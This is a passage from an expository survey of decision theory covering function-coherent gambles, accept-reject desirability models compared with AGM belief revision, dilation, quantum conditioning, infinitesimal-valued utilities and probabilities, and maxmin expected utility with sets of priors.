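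That linearity is the independence axiom in another form, so Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox still applies to it. Many people prefer a large sure prize to a gamble that might pay more but has a small chance of paying nothing, yet prefer the riskier option when both have a large chance of paying nothing. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) replaces sums and multiples with an arbitrary closure operator, a general rule for deducing which further gambles an agent must accept. Gaining money remains desirable and losing it undesirable. The resulting theory can accommodate Allais's choices, and we can recover ordinary coherence by choosing the operator that forms sums and positive multiples. But beliefs and values are no longer separable in general. For some operators, a coherent set need not be the intersection of the maximal coherent sets that contain it, so we cannot always represent an undecided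 agent as a group of decided ones.

Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, makes a more limited change. He takes a continuous, strictly increasing utility function u with u(0) = 0, and gives three axioms for the gambles an agent accepts:

- it accepts no gamble that loses in every state;
- if it accepts g, it accepts any gamble that pays at least as much in every state;
- if it accepts f and g, it accepts the gamble whose utility in each state is λu(f) + μu(g), for any non-negative λ and μ for which such a gamble exists.

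If u(x) = x, the third axiom again gives sums and multiples of payoffs. With another function, it combines utilities instead. Suppose the agent's wealth is 1, the coin is fair, and u(x) = log(1 + x). The agent accepts a gamble when the average of the two utilities is at least zero. It therefore accepts winning 1 on heads and losing 0.5 on tails, where the average is exactly zero. It refuses one and a half times those stakes, winning 1.5 or losing 0.75. But the third axiom, with λ = 2 and μ = 0, requires it to accept winning 3 or losing 0.75, because that gamble doubles the original utilities. Losses of 1 or more fall outside the domain of u, so the agent has no attitude to them. *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025), a companion paper to Wheeler's, describes such restrictions as realistic and develops other ways of combining gambles whose rewards compound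 over time.

Wheeler's representation theorem characterises acceptance by a single linear functional applied to utilities. With finitely many states, a gamble is then acceptable when a weighted sum of its utilities is at least zero. The three axioms alone don't guarantee such a functional. For example, if u(x) = x, an urn agent that accepts (r, b, y) whenever r + 2 × min(b, y) is at least zero satisfies all three, but no single set of weights describes which gambles it accepts. The theorem therefore suits agents with complete attitudes, and representing incomplete attitudes still requires a set of functionals.

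If a single set of positive weights describes the agent, conditioning on an event E agrees with Bayesian conditioning. A gamble that is called off outside E yields 0 there, and since u(0) = 0, those states add nothing to its expected utility. Keeping only these gambles preserves the relative weights of the states inside E, as the ratio formula does.

An agent that discounts delayed rewards may choose inconsistently over time. In one of Wheeler's examples, an investor divides a reward t years away by 1 + 0.5t before applying logarithmic utility. The investor prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a year (utilities of 6.91 and 6.69), but prefers $1,200 in six years to $1,000 in five (5.71 and 5.66). The acceptable gambles at each delay satisfy Wheeler's axioms, but if the investor still discounts this way five years later, it will take the $1,000 it had planned to pass up.

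## Accepting and rejecting options: conditioning as belief revision

A set of desirable gambles lists the gambles an agent would accept. If a gamble is missing from the set, the agent may have rejected it or may have no opinion about it. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) separates these cases by letting the agent reject gambles as well as accept them. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos, 2025) uses a version of this framework to compare conditioning with the rules that logicians have proposed for revising beliefs. Conditioning satisfies all the rules when beliefs are purely logical or when probabilities are precise, but in general it can violate two of them.

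### Accept, reject or neither

An agent that accepts a gamble commits itself to take the gain or loss it yields once the true state is known. An agent that rejects a gamble declares that accepting it would be unreasonable. A gamble is called unresolved if the agent does neither and confusing if the agent does both, in which case the agent's attitudes are inconsistent.

Two more attitudes involve a gamble f and its opposite −f, which turns every gain into a loss and every loss into a gain. The agent is indifferent about f if it accepts both f and −f. It finds f desirable if it accepts f and rejects −f. (Quaeghebeur and his co-authors call such gambles favourable.)

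Let A be the set of gambles the agent accepts and R the set it rejects. Coussement and her co-authors state four conditions of rationality:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to the status quo | 0 ∈ A | The agent accepts the gamble that changes nothing. |
| No confusion | 0 ∉ R | It does not reject that gamble. |
| Deductive closure | If f, g ∈ A and λ, μ > 0, then λf + μg ∈ A | It accepts sums and positive multiples of what it accepts. |
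| No limbo | If r ∈ R, f ∈ A and λ > 0, then λr − f ∈ R | It rejects whatever would commit it to something it has rejected. |

To see why the last condition is needed, suppose the agent rejects r and accepts f, and someone offers it r − f. If it accepted, deductive closure would commit it to accepting the sum of r − f and f, which is r, which it has already rejected. It can avoid this confusion only by rejecting r − f as well. Because of this condition, "no confusion" need only mention the zero gamble, since an agent that both accepted and rejected f would have to reject f − f, which is zero.

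Suppose an agent facing Ellsberg's urn accepts exchanging a bet on black for a bet on red, which is the gamble (1, −1, 0), but rejects exchanging a bet on yellow for a bet on red, which is (1, 0, −1). These statements are consistent. Subtracting the accepted gamble from the rejected one gives (0, 1, −1), so the agent must also reject exchanging a bet on yellow for a bet on black. We would expect this from someone who thinks red is at least as likely as black and yellow is more likely than red.

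Now suppose the agent had said it accepts (0, 1, −1). Its two accepted gambles then add to (1, 0, −1), which it rejects. Its statements are contradictory, even though nothing it accepts leads to a sure loss. In general, a set of statements is contradictory exactly when some rejected gamble is a sum of positive multiples of accepted ones. If the set is finite, a computer can check this by linear programming.

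The agent can repair the contradiction by withdrawing its rejection of (1, 0, −1). It wouldn't help to withdraw only its acceptance of that gamble, because the other two accepted gambles would bring it back. If the agent repairs nothing, inference leaves it accepting and rejecting every gamble, however small the original conflict. (Measuring the size of a contradiction requires a different framework, probabilistic dependency graphs.)

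Explicit rejection also distinguishes two kinds of incomplete preference. A wary agent might reject every gamble on a coin toss whose possible gain is less than twice its possible loss. It then rejects exchanging a bet on heads for a bet on tails, and also the reverse. Another agent may never have considered either exchange. Neither agent ranks the two bets, but only the wary one has rejected the exchanges.

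As with desirable gambles, we recover expected utility if buying and selling prices always coincide, provided the agent accepts sure gains and rejects sure losses. It then accepts every gamble with positive expected value and rejects every gamble with negative expected value. Quaeghebeur and colleagues point out that this does not determine how it treats gambles with an expected value of zero. On de Finetti's reading of a fair price, the agent accepts these gambles too, so nothing is unresolved. It then accepts f in exchange for g exactly when f has at least as high an expected value. On Walley's reading, the agent commits only to buying below the fair price and selling above it, so gambles with an expected value of zero may remain unresolved.

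### Learning as a new indifference

Coussement and her co-authors work with accept-desirability models, in which the agent rejects a gamble only if it accepts the opposite gamble. This restriction excludes the wary agent, which rejects both exchanges and would therefore have to accept both. But it lets us describe the agent completely by the gambles it accepts and those it desires.

Whatever it learns, the agent accepts every gamble that never loses and desires every gamble whose gain is at least some fixed positive amount in every state. The second requirement is weaker than its counterpart in the theory of desirable gambles, where the agent must desire any gamble that might gain and cannot lose. For example, an agent that learns "not yellow" should become indifferent to a free ticket that pays 1 if the ball is yellow, which it could not do if it had to desire the ticket in all circumstances.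 *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025), an earlier paper by the same authors, kept the stronger requirement and therefore had to weaken it each time the agent learned something.

The called-off version of a gamble under an event E pays the same as the gamble if E occurs and zero otherwise. When the agent learns E, it becomes indifferent between any two gambles with the same called-off version. For instance, after learning "not yellow", it no longer distinguishes (3, −2, −10) from (3, −2, 0). Equivalently, it becomes indifferent to every gamble that pays zero throughout E.

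The agent's new attitudes follow from its old ones:

- It accepts f if it previously accepted the called-off version of f.
- It desires f if it previously desired the called-off version of f, or if f is the sum of a gamble it now accepts and a gamble with a guaranteed gain.

The last clause covers cases such as a sure gain of 1. Its called-off version pays nothing outside E, so the agent may have accepted that version without desiring it. The sure gain must still be desirable after the agent learns E.

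Suppose the agent gives each colour a probability of 1/3. It rejects (3, −2, −10), whose expected value is −3. The called-off version under "not yellow", (3, −2, 0), has an expected value of 1/3, so the agent accepts the original gamble after learning that the colour is not yellow.

The same test determines prices, and the earlier calculation for called-off desirable gambles still applies. If the agent has a single probability function P and P(E) is positive, its price for a bet on an event B after learning E is P(B and E)/P(E), which is Bayesian conditioning. We can now also describe the news itself as a set of indifferences that the agent adds to its attitudes, so we can ask whether the news is consistent with what the agent thought before.

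The rule fails if the agent already accepts a gamble that loses 1 when E occurs and pays nothing otherwise. Once the agent learns E, this gamble is equivalent to a sure loss of 1. This happens, for example, when an agent gives yellow probability zero, accepts every gamble whose expected value is zero, and then learns that the ball is yellow.

### Comparing conditioning with the AGM axioms

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to change a set of beliefs, now called AGM after their initials. The agent in this theory believes a set of sentences and everything that follows from them. Expansion adds a new sentence and everything that follows from it together with the old beliefs. If the new sentence conflicts with the old beliefs, the agent ends up believing every sentence. Revision also adds the new sentence, but removes old beliefs where necessary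 to keep the set consistent.

In the natural counterpart of expansion for gambles, the agent keeps all its old attitudes, adds the indifferences that come with E, and closes the result. This usually fails. For example, an agent that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 desires the ticket that pays 1 on yellow, but learning "not yellow" makes it indifferent to that ticket, and it cannot be both. Gärdenfors was inclined to treat conditioning as expansion because he saw it as simply adding a new certainty. Coussement and colleagues treat it as revision, which seems right for an agent described by what it would accept, because such an agent has to give up its desire for the ticket.

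To turn their rule into a complete revision method, they also have to define what happens when conditioning is impossible. If E is the empty event, the result is a total contradiction. If E is possible but the agent has accepted the gamble that loses 1 when E occurs, the agent discards all its old attitudes and keeps only what it takes for granted and the news that E occurred. In the earlier example, the agent that learns "yellow" after ruling it out would also forget that an unrelated coin is fair. They call this step "quite drastic" and chose it for simplicity; other methods would preserve more of the agent's old attitudes.

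Here are the AGM axioms for revision, restated for events.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does conditioning satisfy it in general? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result is a rational model or a total contradiction. | Yes |
| 2 | The result includes the new indifferences. | Yes |
| 3 | The result contains nothing that expansion would not give. | Yes |
| 4 | If the old model is consistent with the event, the result contains everything that expansion would give. | No |
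| 5 | If the event is possible, the result is consistent. | Yes |
| 6 | Equivalent information gives the same result. | Yes, on a loose reading |
| 7 | Learning E and F together gives nothing beyond revising by E and then expanding by F. | Yes |
| 8 | If the model revised by E is consistent with F, learning E and F together gives everything that revising by E and then expanding by F would give. | No |

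Axiom 6 needs a loose reading because conditioning works directly on an event, while the original axiom concerns sentences and their logical consequences.

The counterexample to axiom 4 has four states, represented here by the faces of a four-sided die. The agent's only opinion is that an even number is at least as likely as an odd one. It therefore accepts (−1, 1, −1, 1), which loses 1 on odd faces and gains 1 on even faces, along with whatever follows from this. Someone then tells it that the die landed on 1 or 2.

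The news is consistent with the agent's attitudes. As far as the agent knows, faces 1 and 2 might have all the probability, so it desires no gamble that pays zero on both. Expansion keeps the original gamble and makes the payoffs on 3 and 4 irrelevant, so the agent would then accept (−1, 1, 0, 0), an even-money bet on 2 against 1. Under conditioning, the agent accepts that bet only if it accepted it before the news, and it did not. After conditioning, it accepts only gambles that lose on neither 1 nor 2, so it has no opinion left about which of them came up.

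Conditioning gives the better answer here. One probability function that fits the agent's opinion assigns probability 1/2 to each of faces 1 and 4. On that function, if the die landed on 1 or 2, it must have landed on 1, so an even-money bet on 2 is certain to lose. The agent's opinion about even and odd numbers therefore doesn't support the bet that axiom 4 would require the agent to keep.

Axiom 8 fails in a similar way. Suppose the agent instead accepts (−1, 1, 1, 0). This gamble remains acceptable after the agent learns that the die did not land on 4. If we then expand by "odd", the payoff on 2 becomes irrelevant, and the agent accepts an even-money bet on 3 against 1. If it learns both facts together, it does not accept that bet, because it did not previously accept (−1, 0, 1, 0).

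### Dilation

In the die example, the agent first gave "even" a probability between 1/2 and 1. After hearing "1 or 2", the range is 0 to 1, and it would have been the same after "3 or 4". The agent becomes less precise whichever of the two it hears, which is called dilation. I. J. Good described it in 1974, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in depth in 1993.

Two coins give a more striking case. Coin X is fair. Coin Y is independent of X and lands heads with an unknown probability q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both and tells the agent only whether they match. For every q, the probability of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. The probability that both land heads is q/2, so

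P(X heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q.

If the coins differ, the same calculation gives 1 − q.

| q | X heads, before the news | X heads, after "match" | X heads, after "differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Before the news, every possible q gives heads on X a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, that probability ranges from 0 to 1, whichever report the agent hears. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) discusses a version by the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which Y is a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won.

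Called-off gambles show how the precision is lost. Suppose the agent can buy a bet for 0.4 that pays 1 if X lands heads. The purchase has an expected value of 0.1 for every q, so the agent accepts it. We can split it into two parts, one called off unless the coins match and the other called off unless they differ. Their expected values are (q − 0.4)/2 and (0.6 − q)/2, which always add up to 0.1. The first is negative when q is below 0.4 and the second is negative when q is above 0.6, so each part hedges the other. When the agent learns whether the coins match, only one part remains, and the agent no longer accepts the purchase.

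Some people take dilation as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Before the report, the agent would pay almost 1/2 for the bet on X, yet it knows that it will pay nothing for the bet after either report. If it values gambles by their lowest expected value, it may even pay to avoid hearing the report. In dilation's defence, once the agent knows that the coins match, X landed heads if and only if Y did, and the agent never had any opinion about Y. The report is no evidence about q, since a match was equally likely under every value of q. An agent could escape dilation by setting q to 1/2 at the start, but it would then be claiming knowledge about Y that it lacks.

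Coussement and colleagues leave the choice open. Those who find dilation unreasonable can keep axioms 4 and 8 and reject the conditioning rule, while those who accept dilation have a reason to doubt that the axioms hold for all beliefs. The die is a stronger case against axiom 4 than the two coins, because the axiom does not apply to the coins. Before the report, the agent desires a ticket that pays if the coins differ, so the news that they match conflicts with its earlier attitudes.

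### Two cases in which every axiom holds

The first case is classical propositional logic. We can express certainty about a proposition B as accepting a gamble that loses 1 if B is false and pays nothing if B is true. If an agent accepts such a gamble for each proposition in a consistent set, the closure of its attitudes matches logical deduction. It accepts a gamble exactly when some proposition it believes guarantees that the gamble will not lose.

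When this agent learns an event consistent with its beliefs, conditioning adds the event and draws the consequences, just as expansion does. Axiom 4 holds because calling off a gamble can't make it unacceptable. If B implies that the gamble will not lose, B also implies that the called-off version will not lose. This was not true for the agent in the die example, whose acceptance of a gamble depended on balancing gains in some states against losses in others.

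If the event contradicts its beliefs, the agent discards them all and believes only the event and what follows from it. Suppose it believes that the ball is not yellow and that a coin landed heads. If it learns "not black", it concludes that the ball is red and still believes that the coin landed heads. If it learns "yellow" instead, it no longer has any belief about how the coin landed.

The other case is an agent with full conditional probabilities. Such an agent has a probability function P(· | B) for every non-empty event B, even if B has probability zero. Each function gives B itself probability 1, and the functions fit together by the product rule

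P(A and C | B) = P(A | B and C) × P(C | B),

which must hold whenever B and C can occur together. For each B, the agent accepts buying any gamble below its expected value given B, with the purchase called off unless B occurs. It does not accept the gamble that loses 1 if B occurs and pays nothing otherwise, so it can condition on every non-empty event.

An agent that gives black probability zero can therefore still consider a coin fair after learning "black", as some agents described by desirable gambles could. In general, learning E removes every statement about bets conditional on events that are not contained in E, and adds indifference to whatever happens outside E. Probabilities conditional on events inside E do not change. The agent loses far less than under the drastic rule, because it has said in advance what it would think after a surprise.

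Axioms 4 and 8 both hold for these agents, but axiom 4 constrains them very little. The agent's attitudes are consistent with E only if P(E | B) = 1 for every event B that overlaps E. With finitely many states, this means the agent treats each state outside E as infinitely less likely than each state inside it. An agent that gives every colour in the urn a probability of 1/3 meets this condition only for the event that includes all three. For any more informative event, expansion leads to a contradiction, so axiom 4 does not constrain how the agent should revise.

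### Quantum measurements as options

In the general results, options need not be gambles on a set of states, but it must be possible to add them and multiply them by numbers. Calling off must preserve sums and multiples, have no further effect when repeated, and never turn an option that cannot lose into one that can. Measurements on a quantum system meet these requirements.

The options are now measurements, represented by Hermitian matrices, and the agent receives the measured value as its payoff. The simplest events correspond to subspaces of the system's state space. If Π is the projection onto such a subspace, the called-off version of a measurement M is ΠMΠ. An agent with precise attitudes has a density matrix ρ in place of a probability function, and its price for M is the trace of ρM. When the event has positive probability, the conditioning rule replaces ρ with

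ρ′ = ΠρΠ / Tr(ΠρΠ).

This is Lüders' rule, the standard quantum counterpart of Bayesian conditioning.

Suppose a measurement of a particle's spin pays 1 for "right" and −1 for "left". The agent is certain of "right", so its price for the measurement is 1. The agent then learns from another measurement that the spin is "up". The called-off version of the left-right measurement under "up" is the zero matrix, so the agent's price for the left-right measurement falls to 0. Classical conditioning on an event of positive probability cannot make an agent uncertain of something it was certain of before.

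An event can also be a set of mutually orthogonal subspaces. The called-off version is then the sum of the terms ΠMΠ, one for each subspace. De Vos and de Cooman (2025) argue in *Conditioning through indifference in quantum mechanics* that the theory needs these events because they too correspond to physical processes.

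## Coherent preferences without continuity: utilities in an extended number system

An agent with full conditional probabilities can treat one state as infinitely less likely than another, but it needs a separate probability function for every event. One function is enough if its values may include infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal power series representations in probability and expected utility theory*, prove that every complete and coherent ranking of gambles has a representation of this kind, without assuming the Archimedean condition. When every gamble has a price that is a real number, the representation reduces to ordinary expected values.

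### Preferences that break the Archimedean condition

*Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) explains that the Archimedean condition is meant to guarantee that real numbers can express the agent's preferences. Real numbers can't express some preferences. Suppose a pointer may stop at any angle on a dial, and the agent considers all angles equally likely. A bet that pays 1 if the pointer stops at exactly 90 degrees might win and cannot lose, so the agent prefers it to nothing. If the bet had a positive real value, that value would exceed 1/n for some whole number n. Bets on n different angles would then be worth more than 1 together, although at most one of them can pay. Real-valued expected utility therefore has to value the bet at 0, the same as nothing.

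The agent violates the Archimedean axiom. It prefers the bet to nothing, and nothing to a sure loss of 1. The axiom then requires some mixture of the bet and the loss, with a small enough chance of the loss, to be better than nothing. But for this agent any positive real probability of losing 1, however small, outweighs the bet.

Someone who regards protecting species as a moral duty may accept no sum of money as compensation for an extinction. *When no price is right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and gives others. We could write this person's utility as s + mε, where s is the chance that the species survives, m is money and ε is infinitesimal. This preference is extreme, since even a one-in-a-trillion drop in s outweighs any fortune. The condition can also fail with only two states, as it does for the earlier agent that treats tails as infinitesimally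 more probable than heads.

### Coherence without transitivity

In Pedersen and Alexander's theory, "f is at least as good as g" means that the agent is committed to giving up g in exchange for f. Payoffs are in units of utility, as they were for desirable gambles. Take any finite list of such comparisons, with f₁ at least as good as g₁, and so on up to fₙ and gₙ, and any positive real numbers c₁ to cₙ. The agent is incoherent if, for some such list,

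Σ cᵢgᵢ ≥ Σ cᵢfᵢ in every state,

and at least one of two further things is true:

- for some i, the agent would exchange gᵢ for fᵢ but not fᵢ for gᵢ;
- the total it gives up dominates the total it receives.

So a coherent agent makes a set of exchanges that brings no gain in any state only if it is indifferent about each exchange and the total it gives up does not dominate what it receives.

The theory does not specify what "dominates" means. De Finetti used uniform dominance, under which one gamble must pay more than the other by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Weak dominance requires only that it never pay less and that it pay more in at least one state. In the pointer example, an agent that is indifferent between nothing and the bet on 90 degrees can be coherent under uniform dominance but not under weak dominance.

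The definition does not include transitivity. An agent may find f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, and leave f and h unranked. If it does rank them, however, it can't strictly prefer h to f. Otherwise it would exchange h for g, g for f and f for h, ending where it started despite strictly preferring the last exchange. Coherence therefore makes any complete ranking transitive without a separate axiom.

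However, the definition counts an agent as strictly preferring f if it accepts f for g and has said nothing about the reverse exchange. Schervish and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a second relation for unambiguous strict preference. Their example is an agent that follows a panel of experts. If some experts prefer f and the others are indifferent, the agent accepts f for g but may not yet have decided whether to refuse the reverse exchange.

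### The representation theorem

Pedersen and Alexander prove two main results. First, any coherent system of comparisons on one collection of gambles extends to a coherent system on any larger collection, and the extension keeps every strict preference. Second, take a complete and transitive ranking of a linear space of gambles, meaning a collection closed under sums and real multiples, and suppose that the space includes every constant gamble. The ranking is coherent if and only if there is an ordered number system containing the reals, and a function E from gambles to that system, such that

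- f is at least as good as g exactly when E(f) ≥ E(g);
- E(1) = 1;
- E(rf + sg) = rE(f) + sE(g) for all real r and s;
- E(f) > E(g) whenever f dominates g in the chosen sense.

The number system can consist of formal power series, which are sums such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε² with real coefficients. To compare two series, we find the lowest power of ε at which they differ, and the series with the larger coefficient there is larger. So 0.5 + 2ε is greater than 0.5 + ε + 1000ε², and 0.001 is greater than 1000ε. The exponents may be negative, which gives infinite numbers such as 1/ε. They may come from any ordered group, provided every non-empty set of the exponents in a series has a smallest member. Some preferences have too many levels of importance for whole-number exponents to represent.

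This result builds on two older theorems. Hölder's theorem of 1901 embeds an ordered linear space in the real numbers if none of its elements is infinitely larger than another. Hahn's embedding theorem covers every ordered linear space by using series instead of real numbers. Pedersen and Alexander strengthen Hahn's theorem by embedding the space in a system where we can also multiply and divide, which will matter for conditioning.

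The theorem covers preferences that real-valued utilities cannot represent. For example, any complete and transitive ranking of bets on single states is coherent, even if it has more distinct ranks than there are real numbers. Economists often model such preferences with a list of real-valued expected utilities, each breaking ties left by those before it. Schervish and colleagues report that utility functions with infinitesimal values can represent all the preferences that such lists can, and some that no list can.

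### Recovering de Finetti's expectation

We recover de Finetti's theory by using uniform dominance and adding three requirements: every gamble has bounded payoffs, the agent can compare any two gambles, and every gamble has a price, meaning a real number p such that the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure p. If the gambles form a linear space containing the constants, the agent is then coherent exactly when it ranks gambles by their prices and those prices form a real-valued expectation. The price of a bet on an event is again the event's probability, and, as in Savage's theory, probabilities need only be additive over finitely many disjoint events.

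The third requirement removes the infinitesimals. A bounded gamble can't have an infinite value, so its value differs from exactly one real number by at most an infinitesimal. If the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a real sum, the difference must be zero. For bounded gambles and complete coherent preferences, requiring real prices is equivalent to the Archimedean condition. The agent with the pointer can't have real prices and respect weak dominance, because it would have to give each angle the same positive real probability.

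The result does not depend on real payoffs in utility, though they are a convenient starting point. Schervish and colleagues extend it to Anscombe and Aumann's acts and to Savage's, and they let the utility of a prize vary with the state. The probabilities then depend on the unit of account, as in Karni's point about rival pairs, and infinitesimals do not remove this dependence.

### Conditioning on events of infinitesimal probability

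Pedersen and Alexander do not give a rule for learning, but we can derive one from their theorem. Let P(B) be the value of a bet that pays 1 if B occurs. If preferences respect weak dominance, P(B) is positive for every event B except the impossible one. Schervish and colleagues define preference given B by calling gambles off, as in the theory of desirable gambles: the agent prefers f to g given B when it prefers the called-off version of f − g to nothing. (If the collection lacks the called-off gambles, the extension result supplies them.) Writing 1_B for the bet on B, this means that E(f × 1_B) is greater than E(g × 1_B). Dividing both sides by P(B) does not change the comparison, so the agent ranks gambles after learning B by

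E(f | B) = E(f × 1_B) / P(B).

When f is a bet on A, this is P(A and B)/P(B), the ordinary ratio formula. It never divides by zero.

Suppose a librarian is almost certain that a book is on its shelf. The only other possibilities are the desk and the returns cart, with weights ε and 2ε.

| Place | Before | Real part | After learning "not on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 − 3ε | 1 | 0 |
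| Desk | ε | 0 | ε/3ε = 1/3 |
| Cart | 2ε | 0 | 2ε/3ε = 2/3 |

If the librarian kept only the real parts of her probabilities, conditioning on the news would mean dividing 0 by 0. Because she also keeps the infinitesimal parts, she already has the relevant preference before the news. She would take a gamble that wins 3 if the book is on the desk, loses 1 if it is on the cart and is called off otherwise, since its value is 3ε − 2ε = ε. After the news, its value is 1/3.

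The number system needs infinite series because conditioning on less surprising news can produce them. If the librarian learns that the book is not on the cart, the probability that it is on the desk becomes ε/(1 − 2ε) = ε + 2ε² + 4ε³ + ⋯. The real parts of the new probabilities are still 1 for the shelf and 0 for the desk, as ordinary conditioning would give. In general, if P(B) is not infinitesimal, this conditioning agrees with ordinary conditioning on the real parts, up to an infinitesimal. If all the values are real, the agreement is exact.

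Under uniform dominance alone, a possible event can have the value zero, and the formula then doesn't define conditioning on it. The derivation therefore relies on the stricter test, so any objection to that test is also an objection to this way of conditioning.

### What choices leave open

The extension result guarantees that an extension exists, but there may be more than one. If the librarian has said only that she prefers a bet on the cart to a bet on the desk, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for shelf, desk and cart extend her preferences, and so do the weights in the table. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of weights, but she doesn't have to choose between them to satisfy it.

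No finite list of her choices between gambles with real payoffs can show that her weights involve ε, because replacing ε with a small enough real number gives weights that fit the same choices. To show that she values the bet on the desk below every positive real price, we would have to see her refuse it at 0.01, 0.001 and so on without end.

Even her complete ranking does not determine how large ε is. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, starts from any infinitesimal-valued probability P and multiplies its infinitesimal part by a positive real number α. If r is the real number infinitely close to P(A), the new probability is

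P′(A) = r + α(P(A) − r).

With α = 10, the librarian's weights become 1 − 30ε, 10ε and 20ε. All her preferences between gambles with real payoffs stay the same, and her probabilities after the news are still 1/3 and 2/3. Pruss concludes that nothing could give us a reason to choose one infinitesimal over another.

Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, defend the hyperreal numbers, the most widely used system with infinitesimals. A transfer principle carries ordinary mathematical statements over to the hyperreals, but it applies only to objects called internal. Bottazzi and Katz consider sample spaces that have an infinite whole number of states but otherwise behave like finite sets. If every state in such a space has infinitesimal probability, multiplying these probabilities by 10 makes them sum to 10, while the whole space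 still has probability 1. The rescaled function is therefore not internal, and they reject it. Each such space has only one internal probability that treats all states alike.

The reply works for such spaces but not for the library book, where one state has a probability close to 1 and the rescaled weights still sum to 1. It seems better to accept that the size of ε is a convention, like the unit of utility, and that only comparisons such as "twice as likely" describe the agent. Pruss's rival functions always yield the same choices between real gambles, so the convention is harmless in decision theory. It is more troubling for anyone who thinks an infinitesimal is a physical chance with one correct value.

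*Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1997) gives axioms under which preferences determine unique infinitesimal probabilities within a particular minimal number system. Rescaling the infinitesimals does not change any choice between real gambles, so this uniqueness must depend on something more, such as options that already involve a reference infinitesimal.

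The philosophers Alan Hájek and Kenny Easwaran had raised a related worry that nobody can single out one hyperreal system from the many available. Pedersen and Alexander's theorem partly resolves it. Their number system is, up to a relabelling of its elements, the smallest of its kind that contains the agent's ranking, so the ranking determines the system but not every value in it. Bottazzi and Katz consider power series less useful than hyperreals because power series lack a transfer principle and a well-developed theory of integration. Those tools would matter for modelling a continuous process, but the representation theorem uses only finite combinations of gambles.

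### Conflicts with symmetry

Timothy Williamson objected in 2007 that infinitesimal probabilities treat similar events differently. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. The event that every toss lands heads seems exactly the same in kind as the event that every toss after the first lands heads, since each is an endless run of heads. But the first event has half the probability of the second, so the two probabilities can be equal only if both are zero.

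Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, answer that the argument assumes a particular mathematical model, in which the ordinary whole numbers label the tosses. If we instead model a vast number of tosses by an infinite whole number H, removing one toss leaves H − 1, so the two runs have different lengths and we have no reason to expect equal probabilities. The objection therefore depends on the model, but this reply does not help someone who accepts Williamson's description of the tosses. On that description, the second event happens whenever the first does and in one further case, so weak dominance requires the agent to prefer a bet on the second, however similar the two events look.

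The same conflict arises with the dial. If we mark it at angles of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, in radians, no two marks land on the same point. Rotating all the marks by one radian gives the same set without the mark at 0. A bet on the original marks therefore weakly dominates a bet on the rotated ones, so the agent can't value them equally even if it thinks the dial is uniform. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* extends the problem to simple, non-overlapping sets and concludes that laws of physics that are the same everywhere could not determine chances of this kind.

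Pruss prefers real-valued probabilities, which preserve the symmetries but assign zero to some possible events. Bottazzi and Katz doubt that symmetry under every real rotation is part of the physical process. One of their models has infinitely many equally spaced points and is symmetric under every rotation by a rational fraction of a circle. For sets with a well-defined length, it agrees with the usual probability up to an infinitesimal. They also argue that physical intuition does not determine a unique model, with or without infinitesimals. An agent choosing between gambles must therefore either give some possible gains no value or let some rotations affect its preferences.

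Returning to uniform dominance removes these conflicts but leaves one that Schervish and colleagues describe for unbounded gambles. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss n, and a second fair coin is tossed once. Gamble W pays 2ⁿ⁻¹. Gamble X pays 2ⁿ if the second coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and gamble Y pays 1 if it lands heads and 2ⁿ if it lands tails. All three pay 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on, so an agent might expect to be indifferent among them. But X and Y together always pay exactly 1 more than two copies of W, so if the agent were indifferent, a sure gain of 1 would be worth nothing to it. De Finetti's theory avoids the problem by excluding unbounded gambles. Pedersen and Alexander's agent can rank them, but its ranking has to depend on more than how likely each payoff is.

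## Sets of priors, worst-case choice and updates that respect earlier plans

An agent that prefers one act to another only when all its priors agree will leave many pairs of acts unranked. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that it could instead value each act by the lowest expected utility that any of its priors gives. This rule, called maxmin expected utility, ranks every pair of acts and accounts for the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's urn problem. But an agent that follows the rule and conditions each of its priors on new evidence may abandon a plan it made beforehand. One way to prevent this, used in infra-Bayesianism, is to let the agent's new beliefs depend on what it would have received if the evidence had been different.

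### The maxmin rule

The agent has a closed convex set C of priors and one utility function u. The value of an act f is

V(f) = min Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summing over states and minimising over the priors P in C.

For the urn, C is again the set of priors that assign probability 1/3 to red, t to black and 2/3 − t to yellow, where t ranges from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet paying 1 if the ball is | Expected utility | Lowest value |
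|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | t | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1 − t | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

As in Ellsberg's example, the agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single prior is consistent with both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, so the choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

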